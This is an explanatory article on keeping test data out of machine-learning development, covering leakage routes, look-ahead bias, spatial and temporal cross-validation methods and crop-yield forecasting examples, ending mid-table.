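# Keeping Test Data Out of Model Development: Look-Ahead Bias, Masking of Future Data and Held-Out Regions

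## What a held-out test measures and how it goes wrong

Machine learning fits a model to past cases with known outcomes so that it can predict outcomes nobody knows yet. To test the model, developers usually set some of the past cases aside, ask the finished model for predictions on them, and compare the predictions with what happened. The score on this held-out test estimates the error that users will see later. The estimate is sound only if the set-aside cases had no part in building the model. Keeping them out is difficult because they can influence the model without being in its training data.

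The training set is the data an algorithm uses to fit the model's parameters, such as the coefficients of a regression. Developers use the validation set, which is kept out of fitting, to choose between versions of the model, and in particular to set hyperparameters. These are settings, such as the depth of a decision tree, that a person or a search chooses and that fitting doesn't change. The test data are used only to score the finished model. If they form a whole block of places, years or both, they make up a test region. Development is everything that happens before the final score, including cleaning the data, building features (the input variables), fitting, tuning, and choosing the model and the metric.

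A dataset's role depends on how developers use it, whatever they call it. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial aimed mainly at biomedical researchers, classifies data as development data if developers monitor them to decide when to stop training a neural network. Cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and holds out each part in turn, causes similar confusion because developers can use it either to choose a model or to score the chosen one. Using the same run for both causes problems.

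A model scores too well on development data because it has already adapted to them. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme example of a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts for each case the outcome of the most similar case in its training set. When tested on that same training set, the model matches each case to itself and makes no errors, so its perfect score doesn't measure how well it will predict new cases. Choosing between models also adapts to the data, though usually less. The paper's central rule is therefore that the result of a decision can be scored only on data that played no part in that decision.

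### Leakage and the test of legitimacy

Practitioners call it leakage when information crosses this boundary. Kaufman and colleagues' *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target (the outcome to predict) that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". In practice, a developer can apply this definition by asking whether each number that reaches the model would be available when the prediction is really made.

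For a forecast, the question has a date in it. The forecast date is the day on which the forecaster is supposed to issue the forecast, and information from after that day fails the test. If it gets in anyway, the measured score suffers from look-ahead bias. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), a paper on predicting course outcomes early from online-learning records, writes the condition as a formula. Let R be all the records about a case, τ(r) the time stamp of a record r, and t the cutoff. The input x is clean if

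x = φ({r ∈ R : τ(r) ≤ t})

for some fixed function φ, so that nothing dated later than t can affect x. The cut also has to come before any averaging or joining of tables. A season's mean rainfall, computed first and attached to a July forecast afterwards, still has the August rain in it.

Time stamps alone are not enough to keep out later information, because someone may have revised a value after its date. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, therefore require that inputs hold the values observed at the time, without later updates. They say this requirement seems simple but is often hard to meet when databases are constantly revised.

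A list of forbidden variables is not enough to prevent leakage, because whether a variable leaks depends on what the model is for. Rosset and colleagues won a 2008 contest in detecting breast cancer from X-ray images. The training data covered 1,712 patients, and the patients' ID numbers turned out to predict cancer. Of the 254 patients with IDs below 20,000, 36% had a malignant tumour; in the two higher ID ranges, fewer than 2% did. The organisers had pooled data from different periods to get more positive cases, and the ID ranges apparently reflected those periods. The ID was leakage if women were placed in the low range because their cancer had already been found. If the ranges only reflected populations with different cancer rates, a model meant for those same populations could fairly use the difference, though a direct indicator of the population would be better than an ID. The pattern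 also held in the contest's test data, so a good held-out score could not have exposed it.

### Four routes

Information about the test data can reach a model through the split between training and test data, the inputs, the developer's choices, and the weights (fitted parameters) of a model that someone else trained beforehand. Each route needs its own defence.

A train-test split leaks information when cases in the two sets are so similar that knowing one reveals the other. Sasse and colleagues describe a collection of brain scans that includes twins and siblings. If one twin is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the model has in effect seen a noisy copy of the test case, and it scores better than it does when families are kept together. Most users want to know how the model will do on people unrelated to those in the training set. Randomly splitting data that is ordered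 in time can cause the same problem. *Don't Push the Button!*, a 2024 survey of leakage risks, gives the example of a developer who randomly splits five years of daily share prices. The model may then train on prices from July 2020 and be tested on prices from January 2020, even though the July prices already reflect trends that began in January.

Inputs can reveal the outcome even when the training and test data are perfectly separated. At IBM, Rosset and colleagues wanted to predict which companies would buy a given product in the year after a fixed date, such as the end of 2006. Text from the companies' websites helped a good deal, but the team had only the current versions of the sites, and many of these named the IBM product that the company had since bought. The team deleted the obvious words by hand and conceded that subtler traces might remain. Products in use have also relied on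 such inputs. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science based on machine learning, cites the sepsis warning tool that the company Epic released to hospitals across the United States. The tool used antibiotics as an input, and doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis.

The developer's choices can carry test information into a model without a single test case entering the training set. Suppose a developer scores K versions on the same test data. Version k has a true error eₖ and a measured error mₖ that is right on average but noisy. The developer keeps the version with the lowest measured error, and then

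E[min(m₁, …, m_K)] ≤ min(e₁, …, e_K),

where E stands for the average over many possible test sets. The winner tends to be a version that had luck with these particular cases. The excess in its score is selection bias. In a constructed example by Baygin and colleagues, 50 versions would each be right on 86% of new cases, and the developer compares them on 200 test cases. If their errors are independent, the best of the 50 will on average score 91.2%. Real versions of a model tend to err on the same cases, which makes the excess smaller, but it does not go away. Preprocessing belongs here too: a developer who fills in missing values using averages over the whole dataset has let the test data shape the model before any training began. The consequences can be serious. Sasse and colleagues recall a study that reported 91% accuracy in predicting suicidality among young people from brain scans,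 in a paper later retracted because of its leakage-prone selection of features.

Pretrained weights are the newest way for test data to leak into model development. Many developers now start from a large language model. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of research that applies such models to computer security, points out that these models are usually trained on broad snapshots of the public internet up to a fixed date, the training cutoff. If the test outcomes were online by then, they may be in the training data, and a model asked to "forecast" a past harvest may simply reproduce a memorized figure. Developers can't fix this by splitting their own data carefully, and they often can't rule it out because companies disclose little about their training data.

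*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured the damage from leakage on 2,047 datasets and found that it varies by more than a factor of ten between kinds of leakage.

### How common the problem is

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews from 17 fields in which researchers had checked their own field's machine-learning papers for errors. Every review reported leakage, and together they identified 294 affected papers.

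They define leakage somewhat more broadly than the legitimacy test does. They list eight types in three groups: no clean separation of training and test data, illegitimate features, and a test set that does not represent the cases the scientific claim is about. The last group includes a study on diagnosing autism that left out the borderline cases. That model received no forbidden information, but its test was easier than the task in a clinic. An easier test also inflates the score, but it needs a different repair. None of the eight types is specific to pretrained weights.

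The two authors keep a running version of the survey online, on Princeton University's page *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. Its table, dated May 2024, lists 648 affected papers from 41 reviews in 30 fields. Roth still cited the same total two years later.

It is less clear what the 648 papers show about science at large. One review of law papers accounts for 156 of them. Twenty of the 41 entries give both the number of papers reviewed and the number with errors. Together, they found errors in 560 of 1,014 papers, with shares ranging from 18 of 122 in a review of neuroimaging to 17 of 17 in one of satellite imaging. A review is listed only if it found errors, so these figures don't show that half of all such papers are faulty. However, Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound, because most reviewers read the papers without looking at the code. Only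 four entries mention leakage from later dates into earlier ones, probably because few of these fields involve forecasting. The low number should not reassure researchers in the fields that do. More recently, *Chasing Shadows* reported data leakage in 57% of the papers it examined, though it covers one young field with an unusual dependence on pretrained models.

To see whether errors overturned papers' conclusions, Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on predicting civil war with complete published code and data. Four contained leakage, and only those four claimed that complex models, such as random forests (averages over many decision trees), clearly beat logistic regression, a standard method that is decades old. One team had filled in missing values for training and test data together, two had reused a dataset with that kind of flaw, and one had used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs.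 After correction, the advantage vanished in three of the papers and shrank in the fourth from 0.14 to 0.01, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So leakage had produced the main finding in this field. According to Princeton University's survey page, a reader could not have caught any of these errors from the text of the papers.

### A maize forecast

A hypothetical example shows why the choice of held-out data matters. On 1 July each year, a model forecasts the October maize yield of every district in a country. The country has 10 regions of 10 districts each and yield records for 20 seasons, which gives 2,000 district-seasons (one district's yield in one season). The developers hold out two whole regions and the last four seasons.

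| | Seasons 1–16 | Seasons 17–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight regions (80 districts) | 1,280 for development | 320 in new years |
| Two regions (20 districts) | 320 in new places | 80 in new places and new years |

The training and validation sets must both come from the 1,280. The other three blocks stay unused until the model is finished, and each then tests a different aspect of it.

The error on the block of new years indicates how far off next October's forecast is likely to be in districts that already report their yields. This is the relevant test for a ministry that already collects these statistics and wants them three months early.

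Testing on new places measures how well the model estimates yields in a region that supplied no yield data, for seasons in which the other regions did. This is useful for filling gaps in historical records, but it does not test forecasting, even if every input stops at 1 July. When the model estimates season 9 in a held-out region, its training set includes the harvests of seasons 9 to 16 from other regions, which nobody had on 1 July of season 9. By the legitimacy test, using those harvests is acceptable for reconstructing past yields but is leakage if the result is used to support a claim about July forecasts.

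The 80 district-seasons in the corner combine the two difficulties. A ministry can use the results on them to judge what to expect if it extends the July forecast to a region without yield statistics. An average over all 720 held-out cases would not be enough to answer any of these questions.

The counts in the table also promise more than they can deliver, since a drought hits many districts at once. Baygin and colleagues give an approximation for the number of independent cases that N related ones are worth:

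N_eff ≈ N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of cases per group and ρ the correlation within a group. Take each season as a group of 80 districts and suppose that ρ is 0.5. The 320 cases in new years are then worth 320 / 40.5, or about eight. At a correlation of 1 they would be worth four, one for each season of weather. The new places have the same weakness, since their 320 cases come from only two regions, and a different pair might have given quite another score.

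## Choosing which places to hold out

In the maize example, the developers could have held out any two of the ten regions, or twenty single districts scattered over the country. These choices give different scores, and the right one depends on where people will use the model, so developers have to settle that first. If the ministry uses the model to fill gaps between districts with yield records, there will nearly always be a recorded yield close by, but in a region without records the nearest recorded yield may be hundreds of kilometres away.

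Distance matters because nearby places tend to have similar values, which statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. Neighbouring districts share their weather and often their soils. When training districts surround a test district, the training set already holds a noisy copy of it, much as it does for the twin in the collection of brain scans.

The variogram measures how far the similarity reaches. To compute it, take all pairs of points about h kilometres apart, square the difference between the two values in each pair, average the squares and halve the result:

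γ(h) = ½ · mean of (zᵢ − zⱼ)² over all pairs about h apart

Pairs of nearby values differ little, so the curve starts low. It rises with distance and usually levels off at a distance called the range. Beyond the range, knowing one value in a pair no longer helps predict the other.

### Forest biomass in central Africa

Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, measured how badly autocorrelation can distort a score. They copied the method behind published maps of carbon in tropical forests. They used inventories of 11.8 million trees on logging concessions in five countries to estimate the biomass of 59,857 one-kilometre pixels. They then removed pixels with thin tree cover, too few plots, fire or recent clearing, which left 28,225. They trained a random forest to predict biomass from 36 inputs,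 nine from the MODIS satellite sensor and 27 describing climate, terrain and soil.

With the pixels split at random into ten parts, the model reached an R² (the squared correlation between predicted and observed biomass) of 0.53. Its typical error was 56.5 tonnes per hectare, or 19% of the mean. But the variogram showed that biomass was correlated between places up to about 120 km apart, and the pixels lay in dense clusters, so nearly every test pixel had training pixels well inside that distance.

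The team then grouped the pixels into 44 clusters, none more than 150 km across, and held out one cluster at a time. R² fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 77.5 tonnes. A model with no inputs, which predicted the training average everywhere, had an error of 82 tonnes.

Pixels on the edge of a cluster still had close neighbours in the next one, so the team also controlled the distance between training and test pixels directly. For each of 1,000 test pixels, they deleted all training pixels within a given radius, from 0 to 150 km, and refitted the model. R² fell from 0.50 at 0 km to about 0.15 at 50 km and was close to zero beyond 100 km. They skipped any test pixel whose climate or reflectance fell outside the range of the remaining training data, so conditions missing from the training set can't explain the drop.

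A model given only each pixel's latitude and longitude did about as well as the full model at every radius. The full model had apparently used its 36 inputs to identify each pixel's location. Another random forest could use those inputs alone to locate a pixel to within about 25 km, and there were usually training pixels with similar biomass nearby. Checking the errors for a spatial pattern, a common diagnostic, would have missed the problem, because the errors showed no such pattern when the model was tested on randomly chosen pixels. The team found something similar in a published world map of nematodes, which are microscopic soil worms. The map had a reported R² of 0.86 from a random split, and a model using coordinates alone reached 0.80.

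This 2020 result is based on ten-year average images from one sensor, whose signal stops responding to biomass at levels far below those in these forests. It doesn't rule out mapping biomass from space, and Ploton and colleagues expected much more from newer radar and laser satellites. But anyone who tests a spatial model can easily compare it with a coordinates-only model.

### The case against spatial splitting

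Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, rejected the remedy. The accuracy of a map, they argue, is a fixed quantity, for instance the root mean squared error (RMSE) over all N of its cells:

RMSE = √( (1/N) · Σ (predicted valueᵢ − true valueᵢ)² )

A random sample of a map's cells is enough to estimate an average over all of them. If surveyors draw the test locations so that every cell has a known, non-zero chance of selection, sampling theory guarantees an unbiased estimate and a valid confidence interval, without any assumption about autocorrelation. Some test locations will fall right next to training points, as they should, because the same proportion of the map's cells do too.

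Spatial splitting, by contrast, tests the model only where prediction is hard. Blocks and buffers (zones around the test points from which developers delete the training data) keep every test point away from the training data, while many cells on the real map have a training point nearby. Removing a block also removes its environment from the training data, so the model may have to extrapolate to a climate that the full training set would have covered. Wadoux and colleagues see no way to keep test points independent while also avoiding extrapolation.

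They tested the methods on an existing biomass map of a 928 by 1,642 km rectangle in the Amazon basin, which they treated as the truth. They drew 500 training cells from the map, fitted a random forest with 28 inputs and compared each method's estimate of the RMSE with the RMSE over the whole map. They did this 500 times for each of three sampling patterns. A separate random test sample gave the correct RMSE on average under all three. Ordinary random cross-validation was nearly right when the training cells lay on a regular grid or at random, but it underestimated the error when they were clustered. Both of Ploton's spatial methods, used here with a radius of 350 km to exceed the local range, overestimated the error. The version that removes training data within a circle around each test point severely overestimated it under all three patterns.

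The two papers disagree less about central Africa than their titles suggest. The inventories there lie in dense clusters with large unsampled gaps between them, and Wadoux's own simulation shows that a random split overstates a model's accuracy on such data. An R² of 0.53 is therefore too high for the map as a whole, though 0.14 may be too low for forest close to a logging concession. Ploton and colleagues also mapped the R² to expect at each pixel, given its distance from the nearest inventory, which is more useful to a reader of the biomass map than either number. Their coordinates-only result holds whichever paper is right about splitting.

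A probability sample requires measuring the outcome at randomly drawn places across the whole target area, which Wadoux and colleagues acknowledge isn't always feasible. A developer who can collect even a small sample should do so, because no rearrangement of existing data provides the same guarantee.

### Matching the distances

In *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) accept that only a probability sample gives an unbiased estimate. They argue that developers without one should stop aiming for independence and instead make the distances between test and training locations match those between prediction and training locations. Filling gaps within a sampled area and predicting in a new area are the two ends of a continuum. Most projects fall between them, since a large gap can be as hard to predict as new territory.

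In *kNNDM*, Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues had already presented k-fold nearest-neighbour distance matching, an algorithm that divides the training points into k parts, or folds, as follows.

1. For every location where the model will predict, measure the distance to the nearest training point. Let G_use(r) be the share of locations with a training point within distance r.
2. Measure the distance from each training point to the nearest other training point. If a statistical test doesn't find these distances shorter than those in step 1, the training points aren't clustered, and a random split will do.
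3. Otherwise, group the training points by their coordinates into q clusters. Try up to 100 values of q, from k to the number of points.
4. For each q, merge the clusters into k folds so that neighbouring clusters tend to land in different folds.
5. For each of these candidate splits, measure the distance from every held-out point to the nearest point outside its fold. This gives a second curve, G_test(r).
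6. Keep the split with the smallest mismatch, W = ∫ |G_test(r) − G_use(r)| dr.

W is the area between the two curves, in units of distance. In a worked example with two folds on the Iberian peninsula, two large clusters gave a W of about 205 km because the test points were much too far from the training points. With 99 small clusters, the test points were too close and W was 40 km. The algorithm would choose 21 clusters, with a W of 19 km. In the paper's simulations, W accounted for 60% to 73% of the variation in how far the estimated scores were from the true ones. W is therefore worth reporting next to the score, however the developers made their split.

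For their 2026 paper, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer repeated Wadoux's Amazon experiment with four sampling patterns, 100 times each. For each method, the table compares the test points' distances from the training data with the distances at which the model would be used.

| Where the training points lie | Random split | Spatial blocks | Distance matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random over the whole area | About right | Too far | About right |
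| In only some parts of the area | Too near | Too far | About right |
| In dense clusters | Too near | Too far | About right |
| Entirely outside the area | Too near | Much closer to right | Much closer to right |

Distance matching gave reliable error estimates for the first three patterns. In the last, where the model had to predict in a new area, both distance matching and spatial blocks underestimated the error. Distance matching can only rearrange the places in the training data, so even folds that are far apart come from the original area. The new area may have combinations of rainfall, temperature and soil not found in the original one, and machine-learning models typically fail on such inputs. The relation between inputs and outcome may also differ there.

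### Where a score applies

Developers can limit their claims about a model's accuracy to its area of applicability, a concept Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma proposed in 2021. This is the part of a map where conditions resemble those under which the model was trained and tested. To find it, developers treat each input as an axis, so that two places with similar rainfall, temperature and soil lie close together however far apart they are on the ground. They then measure how far each new location lies from the training data in this space. They set a threshold using the distances between held-out and training points during cross-validation, and exclude any location beyond it.

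The threshold depends on how the data are split. In a random split, the held-out points closely resemble the training points, so the threshold is low and the area of applicability is small. A high score from a random split may therefore be accurate, but only for a small part of the map. In the Amazon simulation, Linnenbrink and colleagues found that the estimated error was closer to the true error when they excluded predictions outside the area of applicability.

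The method compares only the model's inputs, so it can flag a region with an unfamiliar climate. If irrigation isn't among those inputs, it can't flag a region where farmers irrigate, even though yields there depend much less on rainfall.

### Block size, buffers and the number of regions

Developers who hold out blocks have to decide how large to make them and how much space to leave around them. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (Mahoney, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) compared many settings on 100 simulated landscapes. It defined the true error as the error of a model trained on one landscape and scored on the 99 others, which follow the same rules but have no spatial link to it. The true error averaged 0.715, while random splitting within a landscape estimated it at 0.44.

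The best settings combined blocks with buffers. Blocks covering one-ninth of the landscape, with a buffer about a quarter as wide as the landscape, gave 0.738 and fell within the target range in 61% of runs. In the best settings, the centre of a held-out block lay between 25% and 41% of the landscape's side length from the nearest training data, and the autocorrelation range of the outcome averaged just under 25%. Splitting the landscape into halves overstated the error.

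Spatial splitting did well in Mahoney's experiment and badly in Wadoux's largely because the two teams defined the true error differently. Mahoney and colleagues wanted the error in new areas, while Wadoux and colleagues wanted the average error over a map that already contained training points.

Holding out single points with a buffer around each, much as Ploton and colleagues had done, gave a surprisingly low RMSE of 0.52, even with the widest buffer. This may be partly because Mahoney and colleagues computed the RMSE for each fold and averaged the results. With one case per fold, the RMSE is the absolute error, and an average of absolute errors can't exceed the RMSE of all the cases together. *kNNDM* recommends pooling all held-out predictions before computing any score, which avoids this problem.

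When a model will be used in new places, the spatial range of the outcome is a sensible first guess for the separation. *Comparing statistical learning models in wastewater-based epidemiology* (2026) sorted 152 sewage treatment works into ten blocks whose size roughly matched the spatial range of norovirus concentrations. Estimates of the range are error-prone when the points are few or unevenly spread, so it helps to try more than one block size. *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling* (2025) compared blocks of 200 km and 600 km with a random split.

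Young (2026), in *How Many Independent Samples Does a Satellite Image Contain?*, gives a theoretical reason for basing the separation between blocks on the correlation range. An image of n by n pixels in which correlation persists over r pixels holds on the order of n²/r² independent samples. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with a range of 30 pixels would hold roughly 1,100 independent samples instead of a million. A confidence interval that treats every pixel as independent can be too narrow by a factor proportional to r. Young also proves that blocks achieve the best possible guarantee when the gap between them is proportional to the range, apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor.

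The gap should be longer in directions where correlation extends further, such as along a valley or a coast. With correlation ranges of 50 pixels in one direction and 10 in the other, the count is n²/500. Using 50 in both directions would reduce it to n²/2,500 and discard data unnecessarily. The main theorem assumes that the same statistical pattern holds across the whole image, so its guarantee doesn't extend to a region where the pattern changes.

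Blocks without a buffer leave the points on their edges next to training data, which can change the result of a comparison between models. In *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests* (2026), Ratsakatika, Zotta and colleagues mapped old forest in Romania's Southern Carpathians. They compared ordinary satellite measurements with embeddings, which are numerical summaries of satellite data from large pretrained models. On a scale where guessing scores 0.21 and a perfect model scores 1, the embedding model TESSERA scored 0.84 in six spatial blocks without a buffer. It led both the ordinary measurements and a rival embedding model by 0.08. With a 10 km buffer, those leads shrank to 0.04 and 0.03 respectively, and both confidence intervals included zero.

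A buffer also removes training data, and a model trained on less data usually does worse, regardless of which data were removed. To separate this effect from that of distance, a developer can instead remove the same number of training cases at random, then retrain and score the model. If the model does worse with the buffer than with random removal, the difference is due to the distance between the training data and the held-out region.

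The number of held-out regions matters because regions differ so much. Parajuli, Dahal and Dahal (2026), in *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image—label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley*, trained five neural networks to label land use on 408 image tiles. They scored each network on three random thirds of the tiles and on three contiguous blocks, dropping two tiles at each block boundary. The score, which measures the average overlap between predicted and true areas from 0 to 1, was 0.05 to 0.09 higher under random splitting. They had lost the tiles' coordinates and used export order to approximate location, so the real gap is probably larger.

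The scores also varied 6 to 20 times as much between blocks as between random thirds. One block had rivers in only 3 of its 136 tiles, while the other two had them in 38 and 42. A score from a single held-out block would have reflected mostly the conditions in that block. Parajuli and colleagues report the scores from both kinds of split as bounds on the true performance. That is reasonable for the valley, but both scores could be too optimistic for another city.

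### Leaving out whole farm regions

Crop forecasters can use boundaries that already follow climate and soil. *A Systematic Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Crop Yield Prediction* (Chakravarty, 2026) used seven farm regions defined by the US Department of Agriculture, with maize (corn) and soybean yields from more than 1,200 counties. The study trained all models on data from 2017 to 2021 and used them to predict yields for 2022. The GNN-RNN model uses several years of weather data and shares information between neighbouring counties, while the MMST-ViT model combines weather data with satellite images.

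The table gives the RMSE in bushels per acre. The first figure in each cell is for a model trained in the test region, and the second is for a model trained in three other regions.

| Test region | Soybean, GNN-RNN | Maize, GNN-RNN | Soybean, MMST-ViT | Maize, MMST-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Uplands | 5.5 → 6.9 (+27%) | 26.7 → 27.6 (+3%) | 8.9 → 9.0 (+1%) | 26.1 → 30.9 (+19%) |
| Heartland | 6.2 → 9.8 (+59%) | 22.7 → 27.8 (+22%) | 10.2 → 11.6 (+14%) | 33.4 → 34.9 (+5%) |
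| Northern Great Plains | 7.1 → 11.1 (+56%) | 21.7 → 32.1 (+48%) | 11.3 → 12.2 (+8%) | 43.6 → 50.3 (+15%) |

MMST-ViT lost a smaller percentage of its performance in new regions mainly because it did worse in the regions where it was trained. For soybeans in the Heartland, GNN-RNN trained elsewhere had a lower error than MMST-ViT trained in the Heartland itself. Absolute error is therefore a better guide than percentage loss when choosing a model for a new region.

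In all three cases, the hardest region, the Prairie Gateway, was used for training rather than testing. In another soybean test, Chakravarty trained GNN-RNN on six regions and tested it on the one left out. When that was the Eastern Uplands, R² was between 0.57 and 0.74, depending on the model's settings. When it was the Prairie Gateway, a largely semi-arid region, R² was negative under every setting. (This version of R² is negative when a model does worse than the region's own average yield would.) The error there was 23 to 25 bushels per acre, compared with 7 to 8 in the regions used for training. Chakravarty attributes the failure to the dry climate, irrigation that the weather inputs don't capture, and sparse, noisy yield records, among other things. These are plausible explanations, but the paper doesn't test them separately.

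Distance can't fully explain the errors either, because the error between the same two regions depends on which one the model was trained in. A soybean model trained in the Heartland had an error of 19.3 in the Prairie Gateway, while one trained in the Prairie Gateway had an error of 11.4 in the Heartland. Part of this difference arises because the Prairie Gateway is hard to predict, since even a model trained and tested there had an error of 11.7.

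The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain. Chakravarty chose the models' settings using scores on left-out regions, which probably inflates the results for new regions (discussed in the section on tuning). The two figures in each cell also come from models trained on different data, one region for the first and three for the second, so the gap reflects both distance and the change in training data. The gaps also come from only one season, 2022.

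### Regions for the maize forecast

In the maize example, suppose the country is a square of 10 by 10 districts, each 50 km across, and every region is two districts wide and five deep. The developers hold out the regions in the north-west and south-east corners. In each held-out region, six districts are 50 km from the nearest training district, measured between centres, and the other four are 100 km from it.

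For districts that already report, the held-out years remain the right test. But if the ministry adds an eleventh region of the same shape, bordering the reporting districts along one long side, five of its districts will be 50 km from the nearest yield record and five will be 100 km away. The held-out regions match these distances almost exactly, with a W of 5 km. A buffer would leave the test districts farther from the nearest yield record than the new districts will be, making the test harder than the actual prediction task.

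If 100 km of desert separates the new region from the rest, the distances become 150 and 200 km, and W rises to 105 km. The developers can restore the match by dropping every training district less than 150 km from a held-out one. Six districts in each held-out region then lie 150 km from the training data and four lie 200 km from it, which brings W back to 5 km. This removes 36 of the 80 training districts, so the developers should also score a model trained without 36 randomly chosen districts.

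A variogram of yields within each season shows how much the buffer is likely to matter. The developers should compute it from only the eight development regions, since the yields of the other two must stay unused. If the curve is flat by 50 km, yields in even adjoining districts are nearly independent, and the buffer will do little except reduce the training data. If the curve is still rising at 150 km, a test without the buffer would understate the error beyond the desert.

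Two regions are still a small sample. If one region in ten is irrigated and the developers draw two at random, they will miss it 80% of the time. During development, they can get an idea of how much the error varies by leaving out each of the other eight regions in turn. They should list the errors separately, because an average would hide a region with large errors, such as the Prairie Gateway. They should also check whether the climate and soils of the eleventh region fall within the model's area of applicability. If farmers there irrigate and the model has no input for irrigation, neither that check nor a good match of distances will reveal the problem. The ministry would then need yields from a random sample of fields in the new region before relying on the forecast there.

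## Choosing which years to hold out

Even distant districts can share a season's weather, so their yields tend to rise and fall together. Suppose the developers of the maize forecast ignore this and hold out a random fifth of their 1,280 development cases. For a test district in season 9, the training set contains the season-9 harvests of about 63 of the other 79 districts. The weather inputs can identify the season, so the model can predict something close to what those districts harvested. As with the held-out regions, the score measures how well the model fills gaps in past records instead of how well it forecasts.

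Holding out whole years prevents this, and it also reveals some errors in the data. Asif, Asif and colleagues (2026), in *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan*, predicted wheat and maize yields from a public table of 414 rows. XGBoost (a method that combines many small decision trees) had an R² of 0.994 under a random split, but −0.20 when the team held out whole years. The main reason was probably duplicated data rather than shared weather. A join with a file of nine temperature readings per year had repeated every yield in nine rows, and a random split put copies of the same yield in both the training and test sets. The table held only 46 independent yields, for two crops in 23 years.

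The team then rebuilt the table from United Nations statistics for 1990 to 2024 and held out each year in turn. A straight line through each crop's past yields had a typical error of 0.29 tonnes per hectare, while every model without the calendar year as an input had an error of 0.84 to 1.06. Yields in many countries rise steadily as seeds and farming methods improve, so any test across years needs a trend line as a baseline.

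### Leave-one-year-out or walk-forward

In leave-one-year-out testing, developers hold out each year in turn and train on all the others, including later ones. In a walk-forward test, they train only on earlier years, score the model on the next year, then add that year to the training set and retrain. It is fair to train on a test year after the model has been scored on it, as long as nobody changes the model's design or settings because of the score.

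*CY-Bench* (Kallenberg, Paudel and colleagues, 2026) uses leave-one-year-out for its public dataset of maize yields in 38 countries and wheat yields in 29. This method keeps a year's correlated yields together and tests the model on every extreme year in the record. It also suits short records, which matters here because the dataset's weather and satellite inputs cover only 2003 to 2023, and many countries have yields for only part of that period.

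The objection is that later years help to predict earlier ones, which no forecaster can arrange. How much they help depends on the trend. Suppose yields scatter independently around a straight line with variance σ². A line fitted to n seasons then predicts season t with an expected squared error of

σ² · (1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²),

where the tᵢ are the training seasons and t̄ is their average. Predicting season 9 from the eight seasons before it and the eight after it gives 1.06σ². Predicting season 17 from seasons 1 to 16 gives 1.28σ². The typical error, which is the square root, is about 10% larger for the real forecast even though both lines use 16 seasons.

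That difference is modest, but only if the trend never changes. If a new hybrid raises yields by a tonne per hectare from season 12 onwards, a leave-one-year-out test of season 12 trains on four later seasons that include the gain. A forecaster on 1 July of season 12 has no data from those seasons. Kallenberg and colleagues concede in *CY-Bench* that their method treats years as independent, which may be too strong an assumption when weather persists or one season's crop rotation affects the next. They call it a compromise for small datasets and suggest a rolling test where records are longer. *A Bayesian Ensemble Projection of Climate Change and Technological Impacts* (2025), another crop study, rejected ordinary leave-one-out for the same reason and scored each year using only earlier years.

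Walk-forward testing has its own cost, which Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, expresses as an inequality. Let α be the smallest share of the record in any training set, β the share that the test sets cover between them, and Λ the largest share that any training set takes from after the start of its own test data. Then for any way of splitting the record,

α + β ≤ 1 + Λ.

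Leave-one-year-out on 16 seasons has α = 15/16 and β = 1, so Λ must be 15/16. A walk-forward test has Λ = 0. If it covers the last eight of the 16 seasons, its first model can train on only eight. That model will usually do worse than the one the ministry ends up using, so the average score is too pessimistic. The shortage of data also tends to hurt complex models more than simple ones, so it can change which model looks best. Li recommends reporting the error at each step because the trend gives some indication of how a model trained on the full record would perform.

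*Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* (2026) objects instead that a walk-forward test replays a single history, so a model may suit the order in which events happened. But leave-one-year-out testing uses the same history and only tests the model on more of it.

Walk-forward testing is better for supporting a claim about next October's forecast because it matches how the ministry will make that forecast. Leave-one-year-out is useful when the record is too short for walk-forward testing, or when developers want to see how well a model performs on a drought early in the record.

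### Places are easier to predict than years

Kallenberg, Saxena and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on *CY-Bench*, ran a walk-forward test on its data in *Benchmarking the State of AI for Crop Yield Forecasting*. They used 63 country-crop datasets, 36 for maize and 27 for wheat, with more than 12,000 regions. In each dataset, the last five years were the test set and the two years before them were the validation set. The team ran 30 trials per model to choose settings on the validation years, then froze those settings and walked forward through the five test years, retraining each time. The main results use inputs from the whole growing season, so they are for harvest-time estimates, which are easier than July forecasts.

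The team tested machine-learning models against three baselines: each region's average yield, its yield trend, and LPJmL, a program that simulates crop growth from weather and soil. In each country, they compared the best machine-learning model with the best baseline. For maize, the machine-learning model had the lower error in 26 of 36 countries, and the median reduction was 8.8% (95% interval 2.3% to 12.4%). For wheat, it had the lower error in 21 of 27, with a median reduction of 11.9% (4.6% to 13.8%).

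These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the team picked each country's best model by its error in the test years. The benchmark includes 16 machine-learning models and only three baselines, so selection bias favours machine learning. Picking each country's model by its validation score would have avoided this bias.

The team also scored how well the models predicted differences between places and, separately, differences between years. For places, they correlated predicted and observed yields across regions within each year, and for years, across the test years within each region. The table gives medians across countries. TabICL and TabDPT are models pretrained on large collections of other tabular datasets.

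| Crop and model | Error (% of mean yield) | Pooled R² | Correlation between places | Correlation between years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize, trend | 25.4 | 0.18 | 0.71 | −0.27 |
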